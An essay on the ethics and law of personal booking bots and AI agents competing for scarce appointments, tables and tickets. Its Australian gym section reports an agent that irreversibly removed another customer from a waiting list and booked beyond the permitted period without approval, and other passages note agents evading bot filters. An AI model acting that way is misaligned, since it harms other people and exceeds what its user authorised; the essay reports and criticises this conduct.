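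Unused slots make everyone's odds worse. If a fifth of slots go to people who don't turn up, each of the 100 equal users has a 0.8% chance of being seen, instead of 1%. Hakimov and colleagues describe an extreme case at the German consulate in Beirut in 2014, when many Syrian refugees needed visas. New appointments disappeared almost immediately, yet many went unused because resellers had booked them under false names and hadn't cancelled the ones they failed to sell. Personal bots that book "just in case" would also leave slots unused, though fewer of them.

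Some Chinese ticket apps waste seats in another way, by suggesting that passengers who can't get a direct ticket buy one to a station further down the line. 环球网's *怎么提高候补成功率?* (2026) quotes a railway researcher's objection that the passenger pays for a journey they won't finish, and the seat stays empty for the last stretch while someone who wanted it can't buy it.

Bots can also reduce waste. When a patient cancels at 7 a.m. for a 9 a.m. appointment, people booking by hand may not notice, and the slot may go unused. A bot that books it helps its user and takes nothing from anyone else. If 5% of slots would otherwise go unused and bots fill them all, the average person's chance of being seen rises from 0.95% to 1%. Whether bots fill or waste more appointments probably depends mostly on the booking rules, such as whether one person can hold several slots at once.

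The remaining problem, which Keiwan Wind described, is that bots disadvantage people who would rather not use one. In the earlier example with 60 watchers, if all 40 people who couldn't watch now have bots with a weight of 20, each watcher's chance falls from 1.67% to 0.12%. A watcher who gives in and installs the same bot has a 2.3% chance. As more watchers do the same, the chances of those still booking by hand keep falling, to 0.05% for the last one.

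By then, installing the bot would raise that person's chance to only 1%, which is lower than it was before anyone used a bot but still twenty times their chance without one.

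## Does winning with a bot wrong the person who loses the slot?

When the care worker's bot gets her a dermatology appointment, another patient loses it. That patient is worse off, but this alone doesn't mean she has wronged them. Someone always loses out when there are too few slots, and the loser of a fair coin toss has no complaint against the winner. The other patient has a complaint against the care worker only if they had a claim to the slot, or if she broke a rule she owed it to them to follow.

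### Does being first give anyone a claim?

John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that being first doesn't in itself give anyone a claim, though people who book by hand may feel that a slot was theirs because they would have reached it first. The closest theory John and Millum find for such a claim is John Locke's account of property, in which people come to own natural resources by working on them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Booking a scarce slot can't meet that condition, because whoever books the last campsite leaves none.

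Suppose a government has a small supply of a flu drug and promises to decide by the end of the week who should get it. On Monday, frightened people start queueing for it. John and Millum doubt that this obliges the government to serve them in order, or even to give any weight to the time they spent waiting. Feelings about queues also seem to follow local custom. John and Millum point out that in most of Britain, people who reach a bus stop first expect to board first, while in many parts of the United States the same demand would baffle people.

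The philosopher Johann Go gives queues a larger role in *Just Waiting* (2026), arguing that queueing promotes justice over time, upholds fairness, expresses people's equal standing and respects social norms. Go also rejects the objection that queues add nothing to considerations of need and justice.

Online booking lacks much of what makes a queue valuable, though, because waiting longer doesn't move anyone ahead. A patient who has tried for six weeks has no priority over one who started this morning. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients waiting, and each week it gets ten new patients and has ten free appointments. If it serves people in order, everyone waits ten weeks. If they all compete on equal terms for each appointment, the average wait is still ten weeks, but about 15% of patients still have no appointment after 20 weeks.

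Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, would call this clinic a bottleneck, because everyone eventually gets an appointment. They think a queue is the best way to share the waiting time fairly. They reserve the word "scarcity" for cases in which some people never get the good, such as private rafting trips through the Grand Canyon. The park allows 503 of these trips a year and received over 20,000 applications in 2015. In such cases, they think a lottery is the best way to share the chance of getting the good fairly.

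An online race doesn't give campers equal chances or patients equal waits. Someone who loses a slot in that race has lost something valuable, but it is hard to argue that they deserved it more than the person who got it.

### The duty not to cut in line

John and Millum still think that cutting in line is wrong because it violates a duty of fair play, an idea they take from John Rawls. When people all benefit from a practice because each of them accepts some limits, anyone who takes the benefit owes the others the same restraint. For example, people at a ticket machine stand in line instead of crowding around it. Someone who cuts to the front benefits from their patience and makes all of them wait longer. Trying to cut in would be wrong even if the attempt failed.

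Getting ahead of someone wrongs them only when it breaks the rules. A shopper with two items who cuts in front of someone with a full cart wrongs that person. If she uses the express checkout instead, she may still be served before someone who arrived earlier, but hardly anyone would object, because the store allows it.

Whether a bot user cuts in line depends on the site's rules and on what other users are doing. Suppose a camper has a working script but leaves it off because the site bans bots. That camper has a strong complaint against a rival who runs one. If the site allows bots, the camper has a weaker complaint, because they could have used their script too.

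Many cases fall between these two. The site may say nothing about bots, or ban them in terms that few people read. Most people who book by hand on such a site do so because they don't have a bot, not because they are holding back for the sake of others. They still keep to other limits, such as one account each, and they may reasonably expect to compete with people rather than programs. But their complaint is weaker than the camper's, because the bot user isn't exploiting restraint that other people chose to show.

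The office has duties too. John and Millum argue that an organization that announces a way of allocating a good should stick to it, because applicants have relied on it. An office that bans bots but doesn't try to stop them has arguably let down everyone who obeyed the ban.

### What an unfair queue permits

The duty of fair play applies only when the queue is "sufficiently just". John and Millum think first come, first served is fair when people have roughly equal claims and are equally well placed to compete. They imagine a hospital that gives each patient a button to call a nurse for anything that isn't urgent. If everyone can press the button easily, the nurse can fairly answer the calls in the order they come in.

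Their other example is a refreshments table outside a meeting room. The organizers don't know who will get out first, so they have no reason to expect the queue to favor anyone. Hersch and Rowe reply that people near the door have a better chance whether or not the organizers know it, and that a clever guest can choose a seat there. They add that organizers who want to keep believing the queue is fair have a reason not to find out who sits where. A clinic that has never looked at who gets its 8 a.m. appointments is in much the same position.

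John and Millum accept that queues are sometimes unfair in practice. They cite the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that first come, first served favors patients who are better off and better educated. People who can walk without difficulty reach a physical queue sooner, and some transplant patients join the waiting list earlier because they have better health care. But the rich can also improve their odds in something like a lottery, for example by joining transplant lists in several places. John and Millum would rather repair a queue than assume a lottery is fairer. They suggest letting people with mobility impairments go ahead of others, or replacing a physical queue with a virtual one.

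Online booking is one result of that second idea. It helped people who couldn't stand in line but created new barriers for people who can't be at a screen. Its orderly appearance may hide this problem. Baggini (2017) argues that treating queueing as morally superior confuses fairness with orderliness.

The equalization defense can use John and Millum's condition. If a booking page gives the care worker no real chance, it isn't sufficiently just, and she doesn't owe its other users the restraint she would owe them in a fair queue. The strength of this argument depends on how unjust the page is. A 4% income gap among river rafters seems too small to release anyone from the rules. The warehouse worker who expects to lose $200 in pay to get a free appointment has a stronger case. John and Millum don't say how just a page has to be, and a page that works for most people may still shut out a few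 completely. It seems reasonable to say that people are less bound by a queue's rules if they have no way to join it.

An unfair rule doesn't excuse every breach. A nurse who is on the ward when slots open has a reason to let software book one for her, but that doesn't justify booking three appointments and choosing between them later, or using someone else's name.

The harm also falls on the wrong person. When someone refuses to pay an unfair fee, the office that set it loses the money. But when someone books an appointment with a bot, the clinic still fills the slot and another patient misses out. That patient didn't choose the release time and may dislike it as much as the bot's user does.

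A defender of bots can answer that the other patient's chance was partly a product of the unfair rule. In the earlier example, the 60 watchers did better than in an equal draw because the other 40 people couldn't compete. If those 40 get bots that are no faster than a person, the watchers lose only the extra chance they had from being free at the right time, which hardly seems to wrong them. But if the care worker has the only bot and it is fast, she gets far more than an equal share. The defender's answer therefore justifies only bots that are no faster than a person at a screen.

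The law recognizes some reasons for letting people go ahead of others. In *Queues in Law*, Perry and Zarsky separate exceptions unrelated to wealth, such as consent and special need, from the ways people use money to get around a queue. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, BP's compensation fund handled claims in order, and only claimants in financial need could skip ahead.

The nurse might say that she has a special need too, but she makes the exception for herself, whereas the fund had a rule about who could go first. People without such a need can buy the same bot, and they are then using money to get around the queue.

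### Is a bot just a delegate?

Few people would object if the nurse asked her sister to book for her at 8 a.m., or say that Benjamin Shover cheated when he booked a vaccine appointment for his father. On this argument, a bot is a delegate for people who have no one to ask.

The comparison works as long as the bot does roughly what a sister could do, which is to make one booking for one named person at about human speed. But a sister won't check a page every minute for six weeks, and she can't respond in a tenth of a second. She also gives up her own morning to help, which limits how often anyone will ask her. The argument also needs some limit on whom a delegate may act for, or resellers could use it too, much as those in California did.

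A paid line-stander is a closer match for a commercial bot. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel discusses companies that hire people to hold places in line, and raises two objections. One concerns inequality, because having little money is worse when money can buy more things. The other concerns corruption, because selling access can degrade the thing sold, such as a public seat at a congressional hearing.

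The objection about inequality applies far more to a service like Bot-It, which sells faster plans, than to a free agent that treats every user alike. LPE Project's *the hidden shortages of the market economy* argues that online queues take almost no time, so they need not be less efficient than raising prices when goods run short, and they burden buyers less. But if rich people can pay to get to the front, the queue works like a higher price. Sandel's objection about corruption is harder to apply to a free bot, since nobody is selling the appointment. It applies to a public clinic's slots, though, if the only way to get one is to pay a bot company.

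In three experiments, *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally* found that customers were more satisfied with a queue when it included a hired line-sitter than when it had an express line for people who had paid for priority. One plausible reason is that a line-sitter joins at the back and takes one place, so the people behind wait no longer than if the customer had come in person, whereas someone who buys priority moves ahead of people already waiting. A bot that joins a waitlist for its user resembles the line-sitter, while a paid bot that gets a newly released slot because it is faster resembles the express line.

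People in a queue can also sometimes agree to let someone go ahead of them. *A Market for Time* (2003) describes a field experiment in which customers could earn up to $10 by letting a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and they were more likely to agree when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. A bot user can't ask the people who would lose the slot, because she can't see them.

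People who lose to a bot also have a harder time knowing that they have anything to complain about, because they see only a message that there are no appointments. John and Millum quote the geographer Stuart Corbridge on a more visible case, government offices in rural eastern India where poor women wait for hours while local political bosses walk straight in. Anyone in that line can see who counts for less, which may be more humiliating than losing to a bot.

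### What if everyone did it?

A person who cuts in line needs other people to keep queueing, because if everyone cut, there would be no line to get ahead of. He fails a familiar test, since he makes an exception for himself that he couldn't allow everyone to make.

Bots don't fail the test in the same way, because if everyone who wanted a slot had the same bot, the office would still fill its slots, more or less at random. For a scarce campsite, this is close to the equal draw Hersch and Rowe recommend, though the booking website would get far more traffic.

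The result of the test depends on what the user wants from the bot. A nurse who wants software to take her place at the screen can accept everyone else having it too, because she would still have a chance she didn't have before. Someone who pays for a faster bot to beat the others can't, because the advantage disappears once they all buy it. Diogo Mónica, who gave away his code but still hoped to stay ahead of the people using it, seems to have wanted both a chance and an advantage.

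The test has a serious weakness here because it depends on what would happen if everyone had a bot, and many people the nurse competes with don't. Telling a man who relies on a library computer that he would have had a fair chance with an equal bot doesn't help him. To justify her bot to him, the nurse has to consider its effects now.

### When other people already have bots

People who get a bot only because their rivals have one may still take a slot from someone who books by hand, since the bot takes it from whoever would otherwise have had it. This weakens any claim that they are acting in self-defense, which normally harms the attacker.

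The excuse is better when more people already have bots. In the raffle model, a new bot user's gain comes from everyone else in proportion to their speed. Suppose the 60 people who can watch for a slot are 40 office workers and 20 retired people. If each office worker has a bot with a weight of 20 and the retired people book by hand, the retired people hold only 20 of the 820 raffle tickets. About 98% of what the nurse gains from getting a bot then comes from other bot users, who can't easily complain because they would be asking her for restraint they didn't show.

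If someone uses a bot when nobody else has one, any slots they gain come from people who book by hand, and they aren't defending themselves against other bots. They may not know whether others are using bots, though. Losing a slot within a second of its release doesn't prove that a bot took it, because thousands of people may have clicked at the same moment.

Self-defense also has to be proportionate. It might justify a bot about as fast as the ones already in use, but not one that is ten times faster. This limit is hard to keep in practice because each user compares their bot with the fastest rival they can imagine and can call any upgrade defensive. People who still book by hand lose a few more slots with each upgrade, even if most of the slots it wins would otherwise have gone to other bots.

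### Speed as a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things whose value depends on where one stands relative to other people. A spectator who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if all the spectators do it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later applied the idea to education, where a qualification is worth less in the job market when other applicants have better ones. They pointed out that taking away some people's advantage can make the others better off.

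Swift accused parents who use private schools of buying their children a better place in the queue for universities and jobs. Jago and Kidd defend this charge in *Private Schools and Queue-Jumping* against the philosopher John White, who argued that pupils who miss a university place may still have good lives, so it is hard to see how they were harmed. Jago and Kidd answer that a person can suffer serious harm and still have a good life overall. Someone who waits another month for a skin examination may turn out to be fine, but has still lost something.

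White also argued that a university may fairly choose the most able applicants, even if private schooling made them so. Jago and Kidd compare this to a cinema with 100 seats that sells tickets in order when its doors open. Someone who pushes to the front just before the doors open takes a seat from the hundredth person in line. To judge whether the sale was fair, we have to know how people got their places. For the same reason, a bot user can't defend herself simply by saying that her request arrived first, and neither can an office worker whose job happens to leave him free at 8 a.m.

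The bot's speed is a positional good, because being two seconds faster helps only if other people are slower, whereas a skin examination does a patient just as much good if many other people have one. If the clinic slowed every bot to the same pace, it would still see as many patients.

The time a bot saves its user isn't a positional good, because if every patient could stop refreshing the page, they would all gain some free time. A bot may also fill a late cancellation that nobody else would have noticed. The objection about positional goods is therefore much stronger against a bot that beats other people to a slot than against one that watches for unclaimed openings.

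### Three people with the same bot

Suppose a clinic releases appointments at 8 a.m. and three people use the same free bot to make one booking each. The first is a night-shift nurse who is handing over her patients at that time. The second is a blind man who is at his computer but needs four minutes to complete the form with a screen reader, and the appointments are gone in one minute. The third is a well-paid consultant who works from home, has a fast connection and keeps his mornings free.

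The nurse can't compete without help because the clinic chose to release every appointment at a time when she and many others are working. If her bot responded about as fast as a person, it would give her the chance she would have had on a day off.

The blind man has an even stronger case, because the barrier is the clinic's own form. Whatever the law requires, the clinic could have made a form that he could finish as quickly as anyone else, and his bot corrects that fault. His case also shows that the equalization defense shouldn't be only about free time, since he has plenty of it.

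The consultant already had a good chance of getting a slot. His bot makes booking more convenient and probably faster, but it doesn't remove any disadvantage, so the equalization defense doesn't cover him. He still doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. If the clinic allows bots, he breaks no rule, and if his bot is no faster than he is, the other patients are no worse off than if he had booked by hand. But if the clinic bans bots, he has no excuse, while the nurse and the blind man have at least a partial one.

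The defense doesn't cover everything the other two might do, either. The nurse can be at her screen at 8 a.m. on her days off, like anyone else. The blind man's argument supports using a bot to fill in the form at an ordinary speed, but not to beat every sighted person to the first appointment. A bot that responds in a tenth of a second more than corrects their disadvantage, and they can't defend the extra advantage in the same way.

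Medical need may matter more than any of this. If the consultant has a mole that is changing shape and the nurse has a mild rash, he should see the dermatologist first. John and Millum think first come, first served works best when people have similar needs, or when the office can't easily find out how their needs differ. Bots don't help the office find out who needs an appointment most. They may also make that person less likely to get one, because a very ill person who books by hand might once have made up for a slow start by trying harder than anyone else.

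People would also struggle to hold themselves to a rule based on this distinction. The consultant could easily convince himself that he is too busy to watch a page, and sometimes he would be right. The bot works the same way for all three people, and the clinic sees only their completed forms.

### When the loser is also at a disadvantage

Suppose the nurse's bot takes an appointment that would have gone to a retired man with a small pension and no computer. He goes to the library every morning to check the clinic's page. If nobody else has a bot and a third of the people who can watch the page are retired, about one in three of the slots her bot takes would otherwise have gone to a retired person.

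The bot did make the chances of getting an appointment fairer, because the retired man had a chance each morning and the nurse had none. But he may be poorer and in worse health than she is, and the time he could spend at the library was one of his few advantages. Equalizing the chance of a slot can move appointments from worse-off people to better-off people.

So the defense has to be about how bots affect people overall. It can succeed even if a particular retired man loses, as long as most of the displaced people had better chances than the people who gained. It fails if bots mainly shift slots from older people without phones to employed people with them, which is a real possibility given who uses AI tools today. Even if the defense succeeds, it gives the retired man little reason to accept his loss. He could point out that the clinic might have helped the nurse without taking anything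 from him in particular.

It would be harsh to blame the nurse. She doesn't know who lost the slot to her bot, and someone would also have lost it if she had booked by hand on a day off. But that person may be in a worse position than she is, so she has good reason to take no more than she needs. She can have the bot stop after one booking, cancel at once if her plans change, and leave the earliest appointments to other people if her rash can wait.

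The nurse and the retired man may each have a stronger complaint against the health service than against the other. Young's *Rights and Queues* examines how the two conflict in disputes over housing in South Africa and health care in Canada. If patients have a right to timely care, they don't lose it by being far back in a queue or slow on a booking page, and the service owes both of them an appointment. The nurse's use of a bot and the retired man's mornings at the library don't determine what the service should do when it has too few appointments.

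### The Australian gym case

In all the examples so far, the bot took a slot that was still open. In the gym case of August 2026, however, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. Its user had asked for a place but hadn't explicitly approved removing anyone to get it. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, cites an ABC News report that the agent had also reserved classes beyond the period the gym allowed (ASD, 2026).

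Using an agent to book before booking opens is a clear case of cutting in line. The user gets ahead because everyone else waited for the permitted date. An unfair release time might excuse using software the moment booking opens, but not booking before anyone else is allowed to.

Removing the other customer was worse. That person had joined the waiting list under the gym's rules, which is more than hoping to click first, and the gym had committed itself to honoring their place. None of the arguments for personal booking bots justifies this. A sister who books a class for the nurse has no right to remove a stranger from the list, and if every agent did so, a waiting list would be useless to all of them. Even a blind applicant who couldn't use the gym's website at all would have a complaint against the gym, but no claim to the other customer's place.

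The user didn't intend any of this, which affects how much we should blame them, but the customer still lost the place. ASD calls this behavior specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. People who know that agents sometimes do this have a duty to limit what their own agent can do before using it to compete with others, much as they would with a careless human assistant.

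ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other users. That is awkward for the nurse, who needs the agent because she can't look at her phone, but she could approve the dates in advance and allow the agent only to complete the ordinary booking form. If the agent still interfered with another person's booking, she would owe it to that person to tell the gym as soon as she found out, since the gym might be able to restore a place that the agent could not.

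## What do laws, platforms and AI developers allow?

Whether using a bot counts as cutting in line depends partly on the rules. Some lawmakers and companies want to stop resale, some want to protect purchase limits, and others object to automation itself. Most laws against bots don't apply to someone whose bot books one appointment in their own name, because that person isn't reselling anything or exceeding a limit. The booking site's terms may still ban the bot.

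### Laws on tickets and tables

The US Congress passed the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, to protect fair access to event tickets. The Act bans circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted rules on purchase limits or the order of purchase. The exceptions cover investigators and security researchers, but not people buying for themselves.

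Suppose a seller makes fans solve a puzzle to enter an online waiting room. If the puzzle protects the purchase limit or the order of the line, a fan whose agent solves it has probably broken the Act, even if she buys only one ticket, for herself. If she solves the puzzle and the agent only fills in the form, she probably hasn't.

The Act therefore targets evasion more than automation. The National Law Review notes that it also applies to certain human actions, and that fines run up to $53,088 per violation. The Act covers only concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues for more than 200 people, so it does not apply to clinic appointments, campsites or restaurant tables. The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce it, but the Act itself does not give fans the right to sue over tickets lost to bots.

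In Britain, *The Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018* makes it an offence to use software designed to help complete an online purchase, but only if the user intends to get more tickets than the seller allows and is acting with a view to someone's financial gain. A father whose bot buys six tickets for his family when the limit is four breaks the seller's terms but doesn't commit this offence if nobody stands to profit.

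Ministers were worried about tickets that sold out quickly and reappeared at much higher prices, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018*. They agreed with an earlier review that ticket sellers should take their own steps against bots, and they left it to sellers to deal with a fan's personal bot.

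New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, covers only resale. It bans third parties from selling reservations without the restaurant's consent, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. Resy, which supported the bill, says the law prohibits listing, promoting, advertising or selling reservations without written consent, and that Florida, Illinois and California have passed similar bills.

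A diner's own bot does none of those things. A company that rents out bots is a harder case. It could argue that it sells software and the customer makes the reservation, but this argument is less convincing if the company charges for each successful booking, as Bot-It does.

New York's ban on reservation resales led Appointment Trader, where people sold restaurant reservations to each other, to stop its New York sales. A typical reservation in the city had cost $80 to $100, rising to more than $200 at peak times. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reported that Appointment Trader planned to test the law with AI. Kathleen Irwin of the state restaurant association had complained that with resale, "only people who can afford to pay are getting the reservation."

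Appointment Trader's founder, Jonas Frey, replied that the ban wouldn't get any more people of ordinary means into the most fashionable restaurants, because the remaining way to get in was to prepay thousands of dollars. Frey had an obvious interest in saying so, but Dorsia, the members' club that takes such prepayments with the restaurants' approval, told Fox Business that its business had grown 35% since the law took effect. The ban gave restaurants control over who profits from their tables, but it is much less clear that it made the tables easier to get for people without money.

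The law may have left fewer tables empty, though. Resy reports that no-shows caused by bots and brokers fell 90% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, and credits both the law and its own detection model. The figure counts no-shows by accounts that Resy deactivated on suspicion of resale or automation, so it depends on which accounts Resy suspected.

### Indian Railways checks identity

Indian Railways instead limited who could book its Tatkal tickets, which it sells at short notice for urgent journeys. Sales for air-conditioned coaches open at 10 a.m. the day before travel. In July 2025 the railway restricted online Tatkal booking to accounts verified with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, then phased in a one-time passcode. It also barred authorized ticket agents from booking during the first 30 minutes of sales.

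The railways minister told parliament in December 2025 that Tatkal tickets were staying available for longer on about two-thirds of the trains that used the online passcode. More time helps people who fill in forms slowly. But the delay for ticket agents also affects people without smartphones who pay a shop to book for them. They now have to wait until 10:30 or go to a station.

None of this bans a passenger's own AI agent by name, but the railway's bot filter makes no exception for one. On September 25, 2026, a journalist in Mumbai needed a train home to Pune but had to cover a story when Tatkal sales opened. *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) describes how he gave the booking to Instinct, a general AI agent that already had his railway login. The site turned the agent away 30 times across 22 browser sessions, and the agent first loaded the page 11 minutes after sales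 opened. By then his first-choice train had no Tatkal seats. The next train had 12, and the agent got one of them after he entered his payment PIN. The booking was complete 21 minutes after sales opened.

Kawale was at work when the tickets went on sale, so he was the sort of user the equalization defense describes. The filter gave people booking by hand an 11-minute head start, and he still got home. This compromise was accidental, since on a more popular train he would have had no ticket. The railway, which blocks about 46% of its incoming traffic as suspected bots, had no way to know that his software was working for one passenger rather than a tout.

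| Rule | Main target | Does it reach a bot that books one slot for its user? |
|---|---|---|
| US BOTS Act | Getting around ticket limits and purchase order | Only for event tickets, if the bot defeats a safeguard |
| UK ticket regulations | Exceeding ticket limits for profit | No |
| New York's restaurant law | Selling tables without consent | No |
| Indian Railways' 2025 rules | Unverified accounts, early bookings by ticket agents | Not by name, but the passcode and filter can stop it |
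| British driving test terms | Automation, booking by anyone but the learner | Yes |
| Resy's terms | Outside automation | Yes |

### When disability law requires another way in

Disability law sometimes requires exceptions to policies, and this could apply to a ban on bots. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes when disabled people need them for access, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. Public bodies have a similar duty. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and to plan for such adjustments before anyone complains.

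The blind man who can't complete a clinic's form fast enough with his screen reader is clearly at a substantial disadvantage, but that doesn't mean the clinic must accept his agent. It could fix the form, hold a slot for him while he completes it, or take his booking by phone. If one of those gives him effective access, the clinic can probably keep its ban.

The other route has to work in time, though. A phone line with a 40-minute wait is useless if every appointment has been booked online by 8:01. If the clinic offers nothing better, it would struggle to justify refusing to let software fill in the form for him, although equal access doesn't entitle him to come first.

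A chronic illness may leave someone asleep or in too much pain to use a screen at unpredictable times. An accessible form wouldn't help her, because she can't count on being available when appointments are released. Unless the clinic will take her request in advance, she has a better argument than the blind man for an agent that also watches for appointments.

The night-shift nurse has no such claim, because working at 8 a.m. isn't a disability. Disability law therefore covers only some of the people to whom the equalization defense applies, and a site that meets its legal duties could still shut out the rest.

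Tests meant to tell humans from machines cause the most direct conflict between disability access and rules against bots. A blind person can't pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, and an audio alternative doesn't help someone who is also deaf. Without an accessible version, they need another person or software to pass the test. Using that software to buy a concert ticket in the United States could violate the BOTS Act. The Act has no exception for disability, although a court might well be reluctant to punish a blind fan, and the ticket seller would have its own duties to answer for.

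Sites are likely to add more of these tests to keep AI agents out. Chris Canal, who heads the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, expects this to make browsing more annoying for people, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026). The tests can also stop software that a site's owner wants to allow. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's verification prompts interrupted Meta's agent, Muse, even though the two companies have a partnership.

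If a clinic lets disabled patients use agents, it could ask them for a doctor's letter. But its booking website would then be collecting medical records, and patients would have to book an appointment to get the letter before they could use an agent.

American rules on accessible seating suggest a lighter method. A ticket seller may ask whether a buyer needs an accessible seat because of a disability, but can't demand proof. It may investigate if it has good cause to suspect fraud. A booking site could likewise accept a patient's word and investigate only accounts that behave like a reseller's.

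A fast bot would tempt far more people to lie than an accessible seat does, so the clinic would also want to limit what the exempt agent can do. It could allow the agent one booking at a time, in the patient's own name, and at most one check of the page every few minutes. If most people need twenty seconds to fill in the form, the agent could take twenty seconds too. A sighted patient who falsely claimed the exemption would then gain no speed. He would still have a chance of getting an appointment released while he slept, which is all the nurse wants as well. With those limits, the clinic might reasonably stop asking who is disabled and let everybody use a slow agent.

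A public body or charity that already knows about someone's disability could also issue a code confirming that they qualify without naming their condition. This protects privacy but leaves out anyone who hasn't managed to get official recognition.

### Resy, the airlines and the telephone

Resy's ban on outside bots applies to diners who want a single table as well as to brokers. In September 2026, an Israeli venture investor asked an agent called Instinct to get a table at a popular Manhattan steakhouse. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour and checked every 0.4 seconds around the release of new tables. Resy blocked the account, which the investor discovered only when he tried to book a different dinner. Resy later restored the account but said it doesn't allow outside bots.

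The investor's agent made 200 requests an hour, ten times as many as Berlin allowed for all users of its appointment finder combined. At the faster rate, it would have made 9,000. Resy had a fair complaint, even though the investor wasn't a reseller. But it penalized him rather than the company that built the agent, and he lost the ability to book by hand too. A disabled diner who depended on an agent would risk the same penalty.

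Diners can now book Resy's American restaurants inside ChatGPT, according to Resy's announcement. They ask for a recommendation, see which tables are free, choose a time and confirm. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Resy also allows bookings through Anthropic's Claude but bans other agents to protect its security and avoid overloading its systems.

The two policies are more compatible than they first seem. The ChatGPT service looks for a table when a person asks for one, which puts little load on the site, while the banned agents keep checking for hours. But a carer who can't watch the page needs software that keeps checking. As Resy describes it, the approved service would save her some typing but wouldn't find a table that someone cancels while she is busy.

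A narrower ban might be enough. Resy's chief executive, Pablo Rivero, told Fox Business that reservation scalping affected fewer than 2% of the restaurants on the platform. He also said, "There's no way that a human can make 100 reservations within two seconds." That is a good reason to block an account making 100 reservations, but it gives little reason to stop a slow agent from looking for a single table at a neighborhood restaurant.

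United Airlines has given more varied reasons for refusing agents. In November 2026 it banned unauthorized personal AI agents, including Muse and OpenAI's Dots, from its website, its app and the travel agencies linked to it. In a statement quoted in O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*, United warned that sharing a login can expose personal information, and that an agent may buy the wrong thing or spend a customer's air miles. It added that passengers have to confirm for themselves at check-in that their bags contain nothing dangerous.

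Some of this also applies to medical bookings. A clinic may need a patient to confirm her symptoms or consent to treatment, and an agent that guesses the answers could do harm. But a booking site can ask the patient to confirm those things after she has the slot. United also had a commercial reason for the ban, since its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to create another middleman. Boris Kreiman, whose company builds AI agents, thinks the security worries are legitimate but that the ban also conveniently protects United's direct sales.

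Delta's position is less clear than United's. Infobae reports that Delta prevents agents from booking flights for their users, but Engadget says only that Delta has no integration for outside agents and hasn't confirmed blocking any on purpose. Afar reports that Delta and Southwest let approved agents help with a booking if the traveler signs in and completes the purchase with the airline.

Some British restaurateurs would rather go back to taking bookings by phone. Muse arrived in Britain in late November 2026. According to The Insider's summary of a report in The Guardian, Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 a.m. each day. One caller sounded almost human but said it was an AI when Strauss asked, and he told it never to call again. Jeremy King, who owns three well-known London restaurants, said his were becoming "more analog"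 and that a good table was easier to get by phone.

A handful of restaurateurs is not a national trend, and the call to Strauss shows that agents can also use a phone. The change would help an older diner who has never installed an app. It would not help a nurse who is on the ward at 11, and it could shut out deaf diners unless the restaurant offers another way to book. Conversation also gives an advantage to people the restaurant already knows. Infostart quotes Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them tables, as saying that clients come to her because of her personal relationships with restaurants.

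### Amazon v. Perplexity

The central question in the main American court case on personal agents is whether an agent that has a customer's permission to use her account also needs the website's permission. The case concerns shopping, but the same question applies to appointments.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser, which logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and bought things for them. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), Amazon alleged that the agent passed for an ordinary browser and kept working after several demands to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered the customers' permission irrelevant because Amazon hadn't authorized the access. The order never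 took effect because Perplexity won a series of stays while it appealed.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar California law. The judges held that these laws concern access by a person and that the agent is a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the customer. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On September 10 the court left its ruling in place. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, and the case continues in the lower court.

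This decision makes it less likely that a court will treat people who use personal bots, or the makers of those bots, as hackers, but it gives users no right to a booking. The judges left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and to bring claims over contracts and other wrongs. A site can also block the agent, as Amazon did to Muse on September 20.

The ruling may protect some designs better than others. Comet runs on the user's own computer. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of how Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's, which is partly why the court saw the customer as the one gaining access. Muse runs its browser on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios, so Amazon could argue that Meta's computer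 is the one gaining access.

That distinction could matter to the people the equalization defense is about. An agent in the cloud can keep checking for openings when its user's phone is off or her connection is slow. If courts protect only agents that run on the user's own device, people with the best devices will benefit most.

### Does refusing an agent refuse the customer?

Meta responded to the blocks in October 2026 by arguing that a business that refuses a personal agent is also refusing the customer it acts for. Perplexity had already made a similar argument against Amazon. Virasoro Virtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing people have a right to an assistant or employee who acts for them.

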